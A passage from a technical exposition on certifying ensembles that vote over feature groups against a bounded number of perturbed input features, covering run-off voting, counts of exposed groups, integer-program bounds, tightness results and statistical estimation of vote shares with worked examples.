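The supplement to their paper misprints the stopping condition, with "min" where the main text has "max". The supplement's own proof uses the maximum, and a small case confirms this. Suppose the winner of the run-off has 4 first-round votes, its rivals have 2 and 4, and it wins ties against both, so the gaps are 2 and 0. Switching one of its votes leaves it with 3, while its rivals have either 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. It stays in the top two in both cases, so D(2, 0) must be at least 1. Using "min" gives 0, which is a valid guarantee but smaller than necessary.

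In the four-model example, both gaps are 1. If one model switches from label 0 to label 1, the first-round votes become 1, 2 and 1, and label 0 keeps second place on the tie-break. Label 0 therefore still wins after any single change in either round. Two changes can make it lose, for instance if models 2 and 3 both switch to label 1. The run-off raises the certified radius from 0 to 1 with the same models and scores.

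The run-off also improves results on real data. Hammoudeh and Lowd applied both voting rules to the same 180-group ensemble on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 24 pixels, certified accuracy was 38.5 percent with plurality voting and 41.6 percent with the run-off. When they chose the number of groups that maximized the median radius, the run-off raised the median from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

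A run-off can also lower the radius of an individual input. Suppose nine models give A five votes, B two and C two, with ties going to A. Plurality voting certifies one change, since the gap is three. But if both models that voted for C score B above A, A wins the second round five to four, and one switch from A to B flips the label. Votes for eliminated classes help the winner only when enough of the models that cast them score it above its opponent.

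Rezaei and colleagues also found that the run-off makes slightly more mistakes on unaltered data, because the second round includes models that classify the input badly. In their experiments, the run-off sometimes certified slightly fewer inputs than plurality voting at small budgets, where certified accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy, and more at large ones.

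## How many groups a few perturbed features can expose

Flipping the label in the 12-feature example takes at least 83 changed votes, and only exposed groups (those with a perturbed feature) can change their votes. One feature can belong to many groups, so perturbing a few features can expose many groups. If no choice of b features exposes 83 groups, no attack that perturbs at most b features can flip the label. The certified radius comes from comparing the largest number of groups that b features can expose with the number of changed votes needed.

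### Disjoint groups and pooled splits

When the groups are disjoint, b perturbed features expose at most b groups, and fewer if some of them share a group. With the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, perturbing features 1 and 4 exposes two groups, while perturbing 1 and 2 exposes only one.

A certificate has to assume that the attacker spreads the changes over as many groups as possible. An attacker who doesn't know the groups does almost as well. Calzavara and colleagues calculate the chance that b features picked at random lie in exactly h of 2b + 1 equal groups:

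$$\Pr(h) = \frac{\binom{2b+1}{h}}{\binom{d}{b}} \sum_{j=0}^{h} (-1)^j \binom{h}{j}\binom{s(h-j)}{b}.$$

Here s is the number of features per group. The sum is the number of ways to pick b features from h given groups with at least one from each group. With 99 features, 11 groups and b = 5, the random attacker exposes five groups 38 percent of the time and four groups 48 percent of the time. Keeping the grouping secret would therefore protect the ensemble very little.

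The Feature Partitioned Forest uses R random splits and has R(2b + 1) trees, of which b perturbed features can expose at most Rb. For the wine forest, with 60 splits and a budget of two features, that is at most 120 of 300 trees.

Two features expose all 120 trees only if no split ever puts them in the same group. A random split of 13 features into five groups, three of size three and two of size two, puts any given pair together with probability 11/78, or about 14 percent. Over 60 splits, a pair shares a group between eight and nine times on average, so a typical pair exposes about 112 trees. If the acceptance test rejects no splits, the chance that at least one of the 78 pairs stays apart in all 60 is below 1 percent. The worst pair in an actual forest therefore almost always exposes slightly fewer than 120 trees, but finding the exact number requires checking the list of groups.

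### All groups of k features

In the all-subsets ensemble, it is easier to count the groups that escape. A group escapes if all k of its features come from the d − b unperturbed ones, so the number of exposed groups is

$$\binom{d}{k} - \binom{d-b}{k}.$$

Levine and Feizi divide this by the number of groups to get the exposed share,

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-b}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}},$$

and prove that no label's vote share can rise or fall by more than Δ. Their proof splits a label's votes into those from exposed groups and those from all other groups. An attack leaves the other groups' votes exactly as they were, and the exposed groups' votes for the label make up between 0 and Δ of the total both before and after. *RobustMask* uses the same probability for texts, with words in place of pixels.

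In the example with d = 12 and k = 3, one perturbed feature exposes 220 − 165 = 55 groups, two expose 220 − 120 = 100, and three expose 220 − 84 = 136. Two features expose ten fewer groups than 55 + 55 because ten groups contain both features, one for each possible third member.

Ignoring the double counting gives a simple upper bound. Each feature belongs to a share k/d of the groups, so b features expose at most a share bk/d. For Levine and Feizi's MNIST ensemble, with k = 45 and d = 784, the two formulas give:

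| Perturbed pixels | Exposed share Δ | Upper bound bk/d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 45.9% |
| 12 | 51.1% | 68.9% |
| 18 | 65.9% | 103.3% |

The simple bound is good for a few pixels and useless for 18.

A program can also mask each feature independently instead of keeping exactly k. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this for text. If β is the chance of masking a word piece, at least one of b changed pieces stays visible with probability 1 − β^b. For the MNIST ensemble, if independent masking keeps 45 pixels on average, at least one of eight changed pixels stays visible with probability 37.7 percent, almost the same as when exactly 45 are kept.

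For a given group size, no list of groups has a smaller worst-case share of exposed groups than the all-subsets ensemble. If b features are perturbed at random, each group of k features contains at least one of them with probability Δ. The average exposed share is therefore Δ for any list of groups, and the worst choice of b features exposes at least that share. When the attacker perturbs one feature, the worst case is 25 percent for both four disjoint groups of three features and the all-subsets ensemble. With two perturbed features, it is 50 percent for the disjoint groups and 45.5 percent for all subsets. With three, it is 75 percent for the disjoint groups and 61.8 percent for all subsets.

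The same argument shows that a few perturbed features can expose more votes when the groups are large. Bryll and colleagues' most accurate ensembles had 25 trees, each using 13 of the 28 features. For two perturbed features, Δ is 72.2 percent, so in any ensemble with the same number of trees and features per tree, some pair of features exposes at least 19 of the 25 votes.

In practice, perturbed features can still expose a smaller share of the groups when the groups are disjoint, because designers make disjoint groups smaller, though this leaves less information for each vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd use 13 or 14 pixels per group on MNIST, so eight perturbed pixels expose at most 8 of their 60 groups, or 13 percent.

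Levine and Feizi point out that their bound applies to the true vote shares, but not necessarily to shares estimated from a sample. If a program used the same 1,000 random groups for every input, an attacker who knew them could perturb the pixels that appear in the most groups. Those pixels would usually expose more than a share Δ of the 1,000 groups.

### Exposed votes that do not help the attacker

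In the all-subsets ensemble, every pair of features exposes the same number of groups, but some pairs are much more useful to an attacker than others. An attacker gains no votes by exposing a group that already votes for the rival label.

In the 12-feature example, the 28 groups that vote B are those with at least two of features 1, 2 and 3. Perturbing features 4 and 5 exposes 100 groups, of which 94 vote A and 6 vote B. If every exposed group votes B after the attack, B wins by 122 votes to 98. Perturbing features 1 and 2 also exposes 100 groups, but 28 of them already vote B, so the attacker can change only 72 votes and A still wins by 120 to 100. Perturbing one feature from each pair, such as 1 and 4, lets the attacker change 80 votes, and A wins by 112 to 108.

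So only the 36 pairs drawn from features 4 to 12 could flip the label. The other 30 pairs expose more than the required 83 groups, but they cannot flip it even if the attacker controls every exposed vote.

*MaskPure* (2024), a text defence that masks random words and has a language model fill the gaps, includes this effect in its certificate. It bounds the fall in a label's vote share by βΔ, where β (not the masking probability above) is the share of exposed groups that voted for the label. β is 0.94 for features 4 and 5, and 0.72 for features 1 and 2. The defender doesn't know which features the attacker will choose, so a valid certificate needs the largest β over all choices. A's overall vote share, 0.873, would be unsafe to use instead, because it is the average of β over all 66 pairs.

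If we know only the vote shares, we have to assume that β is as large as possible. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes the base classifier for which β reaches this maximum. It assigns its votes for the correct label to the exposed masked copies first, and any left over to the unexposed ones. In the 12-feature example, all 100 exposed groups would then vote A, and all of B's 28 votes would come from unexposed groups.

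### Overlapping groups from a fixed list

Many ensembles fall between these designs, with a few hundred overlapping groups and no simple symmetry. Each feature belongs to a set of groups, and the worst attack perturbs the b features whose sets together cover the most groups. Finding these features is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

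The reverse problem is to find the fewest features that expose a required number of groups. This is partial set cover, which is also NP-hard. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses it to show that exact certification is NP-hard when an ensemble's models share training examples. The same reduction applies to shared features.

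The greedy method is a shortcut that starts with the feature in the most groups, then repeatedly adds the feature that exposes the most new groups. It can miss the worst attack. Suppose feature 1 belongs to groups 1, 2, 3 and 4, feature 2 to groups 1, 2 and 5, and feature 3 to groups 3, 4 and 6. If the attacker can perturb two features, the greedy method picks feature 1 and then either of the others, which exposes five groups, while features 2 and 3 together expose all six.

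The greedy result is therefore a possible attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. Turning it into a certificate requires correcting for how far it might be from the worst case. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's setting, if each training example reaches up to 17 models, this can mean dividing the greedy number by as much as 3.4. They found that the correction usually cancelled everything gained by letting the models overlap.

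They use an integer program instead, as do Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. Both papers deal with falsified training examples. Translated to features and a single rival label, the program is

$$\max \sum_j w_j z_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_j \le \sum_{i \in S_j} p_i, \qquad \sum_i p_i \le b, \qquad p_i, z_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

The variable p_i is 1 if the attacker perturbs feature i, and z_j can be 1 only if group j contains a perturbed feature. Setting every weight w_j to 1 counts the exposed groups. To measure how far the vote gap can fall, we set w_j to 2 if group j votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third label and 0 if it votes for the rival. The label is safe from this rival if the maximum is at most the gap, or smaller than the gap when the rival wins ties.

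Hammoudeh and Lowd report that modern solvers often find a nearly optimal solution within seconds. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns an upper bound on the true maximum, which is enough for a valid but slightly weaker certificate. If the attacker can only change a patch of neighbouring pixels, there are few enough possible patches for a program to try them all.

A designer can also limit in advance how many groups each feature belongs to. If no feature belongs to more than Γ of the G groups, exposing more than half of the groups takes more than G/(2Γ) perturbed features. Chen and colleagues build their training sets on this principle, although the formula in their paper uses the number of training examples where the argument requires the number of models.

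### Counting only the features a tree tests

With decision trees, we can rule out many exposed votes by checking which features each tree tested. Each input follows a single path of tests, such as "is feature 7 at most 0.4?", and changing features that this path doesn't test leaves the tree's vote the same.

Calzavara and colleagues use this to compute a separate count for each input. For each feature, they list the trees that classify the input correctly and test that feature on the input's path. They then split each list in two, according to whether the attacker must raise or lower the value to change the test's result. If a test such as "at most 0.4" is true, the attacker must raise the value, and if it is false, the attacker must lower it. A new value can't be both higher and lower than the original, so an attack can use only one of the two lists for each feature.

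They assume that any tree on a chosen list will answer wrongly after the attack and that trees which were already wrong stay wrong. If a forest has 300 trees and 60 are wrong from the start, the attacker has to turn at least 90 more to reach half. Two methods test whether b features could do this:

1. The fast bound adds up the sizes of the b longest lists, with at most one list per feature. It counts a tree twice if the tree is on two of the lists.
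2. The exhaustive bound tries every allowed combination of b lists and counts each tree once.

If either total is below 90, the input is safe. A total of 90 or more doesn't prove that an attack exists, because changing the features may not change the trees' predictions. In the journal version of the paper, Calzavara and colleagues state that a large enough cover is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

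They compared both bounds with a brute-force search, which tries every combination of features and every value that could change a test. The data were breast-cancer records with 30 features, and each forest had about 300 trees. Against an attacker who changes three features, the results were:

| Budget the forest was built for | Brute force | Exhaustive bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
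| 3 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

The percentages are accuracy under attack and lower bounds on that accuracy. The bounds drop sharply in the top row because the forest has only five groups per split, and three features can expose three of them. A large enough cover always exists, but most of these attacks fail in practice.

The bounds also save a lot of time. Brute force took about an hour per record for three changed features. Calzavara and colleagues therefore ran the fast bound on every record, the exhaustive bound on the 20 percent that the fast bound could not clear, and brute force on the 18 percent still left. This cut the average to 36 seconds, nearly all of it spent on brute force. The exhaustive bound cleared only another two percent of the records, but it ran so quickly that skipping it would have saved almost no time.

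Neural networks benefit less from path counting, since a typical network uses every pixel in its group for every picture.

### Spreading each feature over several groups

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried groups that overlap in a regular pattern. They adapted the pattern from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, which spreads training examples over several models. To replace T disjoint groups, the designer chooses a spread φ and proceeds as follows:

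1. Split the features into φT small disjoint blocks.
2. Assign each block to φ of φT models, using the same random offsets for every block.
3. Give each model all the features in its φ blocks, which is about d/T features.

Each model uses as many features as in the disjoint design, and one perturbed feature exposes φ of the φT groups, again a share of 1/T. The advantage is that the φ exposed models may disagree. With disjoint groups, the certificate has to allow for a feature whose one exposed model votes for the winner, but with overlapping groups, even the worst feature may expose some models that already vote for the rival.

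The certificate gives each block a cost,

$$\varphi + (\text{its votes for the winner}) - (\text{its votes for the rival}),$$

which is the most that the gap can shrink if the attacker perturbs features in that block. It adds up the b largest costs and compares the total with the gap. It has to do this for every rival label, because a label with fewer votes than the runner-up may have them in places that help the attacker more.

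In the 12-feature example, let T = 4 and φ = 3, so that each block is a single feature. Feature i belongs to groups i, i + 1 and i + 3, wrapping around from 12 to 1. Groups 2, 3 and 4 each contain two of features 1, 2 and 3 and vote B. The other nine groups vote A, so the gap is six. Feature 5 belongs to groups 5, 6 and 8, which all vote A, so perturbing it can reduce the gap by up to 3 + 3 − 0 = 6. Feature 1 belongs to groups 1, 2 and 4, of which only group 1 votes A, so perturbing it can reduce the gap by at most 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

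Adding up the most that each feature can reduce the gap may overstate the total, because features can share groups. Features 5 and 6 can each reduce the gap by up to six, but both belong to group 6. Together they expose five groups, so they can reduce the gap by at most ten, not 12. The integer program avoids this error but is harder to solve.

For training examples, counting votes this way can improve the certificate substantially. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* applies the new certificate and the older half-gap certificate to the same models. On MNIST with a spread of 32, the new certificate gave a larger radius for 58 percent of test pictures, by an average of about 18 training examples. On CIFAR-10 with the same spread, the radius was larger for 38 percent of pictures, but only by 1.2 examples on average.

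For features, Hammoudeh and Lowd's results were more modest. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with T = 25:

| Perturbed pixels | Random disjoint groups | Overlapping groups, φ = 40 | Evenly spaced disjoint groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 53.0% |
| 12 | 14.2% | 12.7% | 25.0% |

Overlap did better than a random split at small budgets, but it required 1,000 models instead of 25, and an evenly spaced split beat both. On MNIST with T = 60, overlap did better than even spacing at a budget of five pixels (68.4 percent against 66.6) and slightly worse at ten. Hammoudeh and Lowd suspect that overlap falls behind at large budgets because the certificate's sum overstates the damage more as b grows.

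Features also leave less room for overlap than training examples do. Each block needs at least one feature, so φT cannot exceed d. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples but only 1,024 pixels, which limits the spread φ to 40 when T is 25 and to 8 when T is 115. At T = 115, the gain over random groups was at most 0.6 percentage points.

Overlapping groups are more clearly useful for tabular data, where features have no natural spacing and a designer may get an unlucky split. On a weather dataset with T = 11 and a budget of five features, the standard deviation of certified accuracy between runs was 4.4 percentage points for disjoint groups and 1.3 for the largest spread. Average certified accuracy fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.5 percent.

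### When every exposed vote would change

All of these counts except the brute-force search assume that the attacker can switch any exposed vote to the rival. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call the equivalent for training data the unit-cost assumption and, like Mohgaonkar and colleagues, consider it often too pessimistic.

Whether one changed value can flip a group's vote depends on the base classifier. Suppose that in the 12-feature example each value points to either A or B, and each group votes with the majority of its three values. The result is the same, 192 to 28. Of the groups that vote A, 108 contain one value pointing to B, so changing one other value can flip the group's vote. The other 84 contain no such value, so flipping a group's vote takes two changes.

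If the attacker makes features 4 and 5 point to B, only 52 of the 94 exposed A votes switch, and A still wins by 140 to 80. Changing a third feature ties the vote at 110 each, and A wins the tie. The attacker needs to change four features to flip the label, although the exposure count could not rule out a flip with two.

A linear base classifier can behave much worse, because one enormous value can outweigh everything else in its weighted sum. If nothing limits the income column of a table, an attacker can enter an income of a trillion and decide the vote of every group that gives income a nonzero weight. But all the groups receive the same false value, so if a high income counts towards B in some groups and towards A in others, no single value turns them all to B. Pixel values have a limited range, so an attacker can change the weighted sum less by altering one.

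For small groups, a defender can check directly which votes a single changed feature can flip. Hammoudeh and Lowd's MNIST groups contain 784 pixels in total, each with 255 alternative grey levels, so testing every one-pixel change takes about 200,000 evaluations per picture. Testing every pair of changes within the same group takes hundreds of millions. Neither test covers attacks on the training data, which can alter the models.

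Without such a check, the count for the all-subsets ensemble can't be improved much. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives a guarantee for randomized ablation and proves that the guarantee is almost the best possible. For future work, it suggests using information about the base classifier to certify larger radii.

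## From the two counts to a certified radius

In the 12-feature example, label A keeps winning unless at least 83 of the 220 groups change their votes. One perturbed feature exposes only 55 groups, so it cannot flip the label. Two perturbed features expose 100 groups, which could be enough to flip it, so the certified radius is 1.

The same comparison works for every feature-group ensemble. Let E(b) be the largest number of groups that b perturbed features can expose. Let M be the largest number of changed votes that the winning label is certain to survive, which is half the vote gap, rounded down, after subtracting one vote if the rival wins ties. The certified radius is the largest b for which

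$$E(b) \le M.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. A group's vote depends only on the values of its own features, so a group without a perturbed feature votes as it did before.
2. An attacker who perturbs b features exposes at most E(b) groups, so at most E(b) votes change.
3. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the winner and any one rival by at most two.
4. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2E(b), and if E(b) ≤ M, no rival overtakes the winner.

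The last two steps are arithmetic, so a certificate can be wrong only if one of the first two steps fails. Step 1 fails if the program leaks information between groups, for example by rescaling the whole input. Step 2 fails if the attacker can do more than replace b values, for example by inserting a word that shifts all the later ones. Neither step requires the base classifier to be accurate.

The defender doesn't need the original input either. Suppose the filter receives an email that someone may have altered, and computes a radius of at least b for it. If the attacker changed at most b words, the original email is within that radius, so the ensemble gives both versions the same label.

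### Formulas for the main designs

When the groups are disjoint, b perturbed features affect at most b groups, so the radius is M. If 60 groups cast 40 votes for "7", 12 for "9" and 8 for other digits, the gap is 28 and the radius is 14 pixels.

If the groups overlap but no feature belongs to more than Γ of them, b perturbed features can affect at most Γb groups, so the radius is at least ⌊M/Γ⌋. In the wine forest, each feature belongs to one group in each of the 60 rounds, so Γ is 60. If the trees vote 280 to 20, M is 129 or 130, depending on the tie rule, and the radius is at least 2.

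For the all-subsets ensemble, it is easier to divide everything by the number of groups. Write p_A and p_B for the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Δ(b) for the share of groups that b features expose. The label is safe if

$$p_A - p_B > 2\,\Delta(b).$$

In the example, the gap in vote shares is 74.5 percent. Twice the exposed share is 50 percent for one perturbed feature and 90.9 percent for two, so the radius is again 1. The strict inequality rules out ties. A label that wins ties also survives when the gap equals twice the exposed share, as with a vote of 165 to 55, where one perturbed feature can at worst leave each label with 110 votes.

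### Budgets, radii and actual flips

The defender computes the radius, while the perturbation budget is an assumption about the attacker. If the budget exceeds the radius, the label may or may not flip.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a successful attack exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or decline to certify. Comparing E(b) with M is a conservative method. In the 12-feature example, the certified radius is 1, but if each group votes with the majority of its three values, the attacker has to change four features to flip the label.

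A more extreme case is a spam filter whose base classifier votes "legitimate" for every input. No attack can change its label, but the certified radius is still limited because the counting argument allows every exposed vote to change.

### The highest radius a unanimous vote can reach

A unanimous vote among G disjoint groups has a gap of G, so its radius is about G/2. Splitting d features into groups of k gives about d/k groups, so the largest possible radius is about d/(2k). In Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble of 60 groups, the maximum is 30 pixels for an image that every group labels "0" and 29 for any other digit, because ties go to the lowest-numbered label.

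For the all-subsets ensemble, a unanimous vote has a gap of 100 percent, so the exposed share has to stay below one half. In other words, more than half of the groups must escape. We can write the share that escapes as a product with one factor per perturbed feature:

$$\frac{\binom{d-b}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}} = \prod_{i=0}^{b-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{d-i}\right) \le \left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)^{b} \le e^{-bk/d}.$$

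Each factor is the share of the still unexposed groups that the next perturbed feature leaves unexposed. If more than half of the groups escape, then e^(−bk/d) is also more than one half, and so

$$b < \ln 2 \cdot \frac{d}{k} \approx 0.69\,\frac{d}{k}.$$

This ceiling is higher than d/(2k) because groups overlap. Some of the groups that contain a second perturbed feature are already exposed by the first, so the second exposes fewer new groups. No list of groups of size k has a smaller worst-case exposed share than the all-subsets ensemble, so no other list has a higher ceiling.

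For MNIST, with d = 784 and k = 45, the formula gives 12.08. The exact shares put the ceiling slightly lower, at 11 pixels:

| Perturbed pixels | Exposed share Δ | Vote share that the winner must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 44.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | 101.1% |

The last column assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. The winner then needs a share above 50 percent plus Δ, and at 12 pixels even a unanimous vote is not enough. Disjoint groups of about the same size do worse. The 784 pixels can be split into only 17 such groups, and a unanimous vote among 17 groups has a certified radius of 8.

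Smaller groups raise the ceiling on the certified radius, from 5 pixels at k = 100 to 52 at k = 10. But a base classifier that receives 10 pixels of a handwritten digit is often wrong, so the vote is rarely close to unanimous.

### Levine and Feizi's two certificates

In the all-subsets ensemble, an attack can raise or lower any label's vote share by at most Δ. Levine and Feizi derive two certificates from this. The first requires p_A − Δ > 1/2, so the winner keeps more than half of the votes after the attack. The second requires p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ for every rival B, which is the gap condition above. The certificates are equivalent with two labels but can differ a lot with ten. For example, if one digit gets 60 percent of the votes and no other digit gets more than 10 percent, the first certificate gives a radius of 1 pixel for the MNIST ensemble and the second gives 4.

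The first certificate also certifies nothing when the winning label has half of the votes or fewer. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the same weakness in the corresponding certificate for random noise. Levine and Feizi nevertheless used the first certificate in their experiments. It requires an estimate of only one vote share, whereas the second requires the estimates for all the labels to be correct simultaneously.

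### Rounding and the tightness theorem

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, by Jia, Wang and colleagues, improves the second certificate slightly. A true vote share is always a whole number of groups divided by the total, so we can round a lower bound on it up to the next possible share and round an upper bound down.

With 220 groups, rounding the bounds to whole votes can increase the certified radius. Suppose A's share is at least 68.3 percent and B's is at most 18.4 percent. The gap is then at least 49.9 percentage points, just short of the 50 required for one perturbed feature. But 68.3 percent of 220 is 150.26, so A has at least 151 votes, and 18.4 percent is 40.48, so B has at most 40. The gap is therefore at least 111 votes, or 50.5 percentage points, and the radius rises from 0 to 1. With more than 10⁷³ groups, rounding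 shifts each share by less than 10⁻⁷³. Jia and colleagues found that the gain from rounding was negligible on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

Their more important result is that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any attack that changes more features than the radius allows, they construct a base classifier that produces the same vote shares on the original input but makes the original winner lose or tie on the attacked input.

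In the 12-feature example, suppose again that all 100 groups exposed by two features vote A and that B's 28 votes all come from unexposed groups. If the base classifier votes B whenever it receives one of the false values, B wins by 128 to 92 after the attack. Such a classifier is contrived, but we can't rule it out without assumptions about the base classifier.

The theorem applies when only the vote shares are known, but the full list of votes can certify a larger radius. Suppose that A gets 208 of the 220 votes and B gets the other 12, from the groups {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and so on, wrapping around from 12 to 1. The gap is 196, so A remains the predicted label if up to 98 votes change. Two perturbed features expose 100 groups, so the vote shares alone certify a radius of only 1. But each feature belongs to three of the groups that vote B, so any two features expose at least three votes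 that B already has. At most 97 votes can therefore move from A to B, which leaves A ahead by 111 to 109, so the radius is at least 2.

An assumption about the base classifier could help even more. If someone proved that no attack can change more than 80 percent of the exposed votes, the condition would become p_A − p_B > 1.6Δ, and the ceiling for the MNIST ensemble would rise from 11 pixels to 16. Proving this for a neural network is hard because the limit must hold for every combination of false values.

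Cohen and colleagues certify classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an input. They show that when the base classifier is linear and there are two labels, their general certificate already gives the true radius, so extra knowledge about the base classifier cannot increase it.

### Keeping a label among the top few

Some programs return several labels, such as the three most likely ones, and count as correct if the true label is among them. As a reason to certify this weaker property, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* reports that PatchGuard, a defence against attacks on one patch of an image, could certify the top label for only 47.6 percent of the ImageNet pictures it classified correctly.

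To push a label out of the top three, an attacker needs three rivals to overtake it, and each changed vote can go to only one of them. Jia and colleagues' certificate for the top m labels is

$$p_A - \Delta > \min_{1\le t\le m} \frac{P_t + \Delta}{t},$$

where P_t is the sum of the t smallest among the m largest rival shares. With m = 1 this is the ordinary gap condition. For a unanimous vote and m = 3, it requires Δ < 3/4, which raises the MNIST ceiling from 11 pixels to 23. They prove that for m > 1 the radius is at most one feature below the best possible, again assuming nothing about the base classifier.

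For disjoint groups, Hammoudeh and Lowd use a greedy procedure to find how many vote changes a label can take and still stay in the top m. It repeatedly moves a vote from that label to the one currently in place m + 1, and counts the moves that leave the label in the top m. Suppose nine groups give A five votes, B two, C one and D one, with ties going to the earlier letter. A's radius for staying first is 1. Pushing A out of the top two takes three moves, two to C and one to B, so its radius for staying there is 2. The procedure finds the exact worst case for disjoint groups, but it does not carry over to overlapping ones.

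### Estimating the vote shares from a sample

So far we have assumed that we know the vote shares, but Levine and Feizi have to estimate them from two samples of groups, a procedure they took from Cohen and colleagues. The program picks the leading label from the first sample. It then counts that label's votes, K, in a second sample of n groups and uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on the label's true share. It certifies the label only if the bound is above one half.

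If the first sample picks the wrong label, that label's true share cannot be above one half, so the second sample will nearly always lead to an abstention. A poor first sample therefore reduces the number of certificates but does not raise the probability of a false one above the chosen error rate.

The usual lower bound is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the share p that satisfies

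$$\Pr(\text{Binomial}(n, p) \ge K) = \alpha,$$

where α is the error rate that the defender accepts. If the true share were below this p, a count of K or more would be rarer than α. Software usually computes the bound as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K and n − K + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses this form to certify perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints for recognising known images.

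For one picture, 893 of the first 1,000 sampled groups vote "7". This sample is used only to select "7" as the candidate label. In the second sample, 8,900 of 10,000 groups vote "7", which at α = 0.05 gives a lower bound of 88.5 percent on the share of all groups that vote "7". Eight perturbed pixels expose 37.8 percent of the groups, which leaves "7" with at least 50.7 percent. Nine pixels expose 41.4 percent and leave a guaranteed share of only 47.1 percent, less than a majority, so the certified radius is 8.

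If the second sample also had only 1,000 groups and 890 of them voted "7", the observed share would be the same, but the bound would drop to 87.2 percent. Subtracting 37.8 leaves 49.4 percent, so the radius would be 7. The picture and the classifier are the same, so the radius is one pixel smaller only because the sample is smaller.

The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points with 1,000 votes and 0.5 with 10,000, so ten times as many votes make it roughly three times smaller. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of approximation for random noise to predict how the expected radius depends on the sample size. Here, an even larger sample would not certify a radius of 9, because that requires a share above 91.4 percent and the true share appears to be about 89 percent.

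When all n sampled votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n). For the MNIST ensemble with α = 0.05, 151 unanimous votes are enough to certify the full 11 pixels, and more votes cannot increase that radius. Cohen and colleagues' certificate for Gaussian noise has no maximum radius, but the radius grows very slowly with the number of votes. Even if all votes agree, certifying a distance of four standard deviations of the noise with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 100,000 votes.

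Samples of that size take a lot of computation for large images, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid them. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second neural network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates its predictions once with conformal calibration. Unlike fresh sampling for each input, conformal calibration usually requires new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration inputs.

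*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) keeps the sampling but tries to draw just enough votes. It uses confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a defender can check the bound after every few votes and stop when it is good enough. Doing this with the Clopper-Pearson bound would add another chance of error at each check. The paper also introduces a strictly better version of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

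Using the gap certificate requires a lower bound for the winner and an upper bound for each rival. To make all the bounds hold at once, Jia and colleagues divide α by the number of labels and compute a separate bound for each label. Levine and Feizi had worried that this could add a lot of error when there are many labels, but with Jia and colleagues' 100,000 votes, it adds little. On ImageNet, dividing α = 0.001 by 1,000 labels widens the margin for a share of 60 percent from about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Knowing that the runner-up is far behind more than makes up for the wider margin. With one perturbed pixel, the separate bounds raised certified accuracy from 60.2 to 63.4 percent on ImageNet and from 70.4 to 74.6 percent on CIFAR-10.

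In Jia and colleagues' comparison, Levine and Feizi's method with the separate bounds has the same certified accuracy as the new method at every budget tested. So for the top label, the improvement came from better estimates of the vote shares. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead credit Jia and colleagues' improved analysis with tightening certificates that were often loose.

### What "with probability at least 1 − α" refers to

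The probability refers to the random draw of groups. Before the draw, the chance that the procedure will issue a false certificate for a given input is at most α. If the lower bound is correct, the certificate covers every attack within the radius. An α of 5 percent therefore does not mean that each attack has a 5 percent chance of success, or that 5 percent of attacks succeed.

α limits how often the procedure returns a wrong certificate, but it does not give the chance that a particular certificate is wrong. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the probability of finding an adversarial example within the radius at less than 0.1 percent when α is 0.001, which is right for the procedure but not for a particular certificate. If a picture has a true radius of 7, for example, any certificate of 8 for it is wrong, whatever the value of α.

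For the same reason, a defender must not rerun the procedure until it returns a satisfactory radius. With α = 0.05 and 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 64 percent.

Over a test set of 10,000 pictures, α = 0.05 allows up to 500 false certificates on average. The real number should be much smaller, because a certificate can be false only if the sample overstates the vote share enough to cross a threshold, and few pictures are that close to a threshold. When the lower bound is too high, the radius may still be correct, since real attacks rarely change every exposed vote. Levine and Feizi repeated their certification on MNIST and ImageNet with α = 0.001 and 100,000 votes, and the median radii did not change.

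### Abstaining

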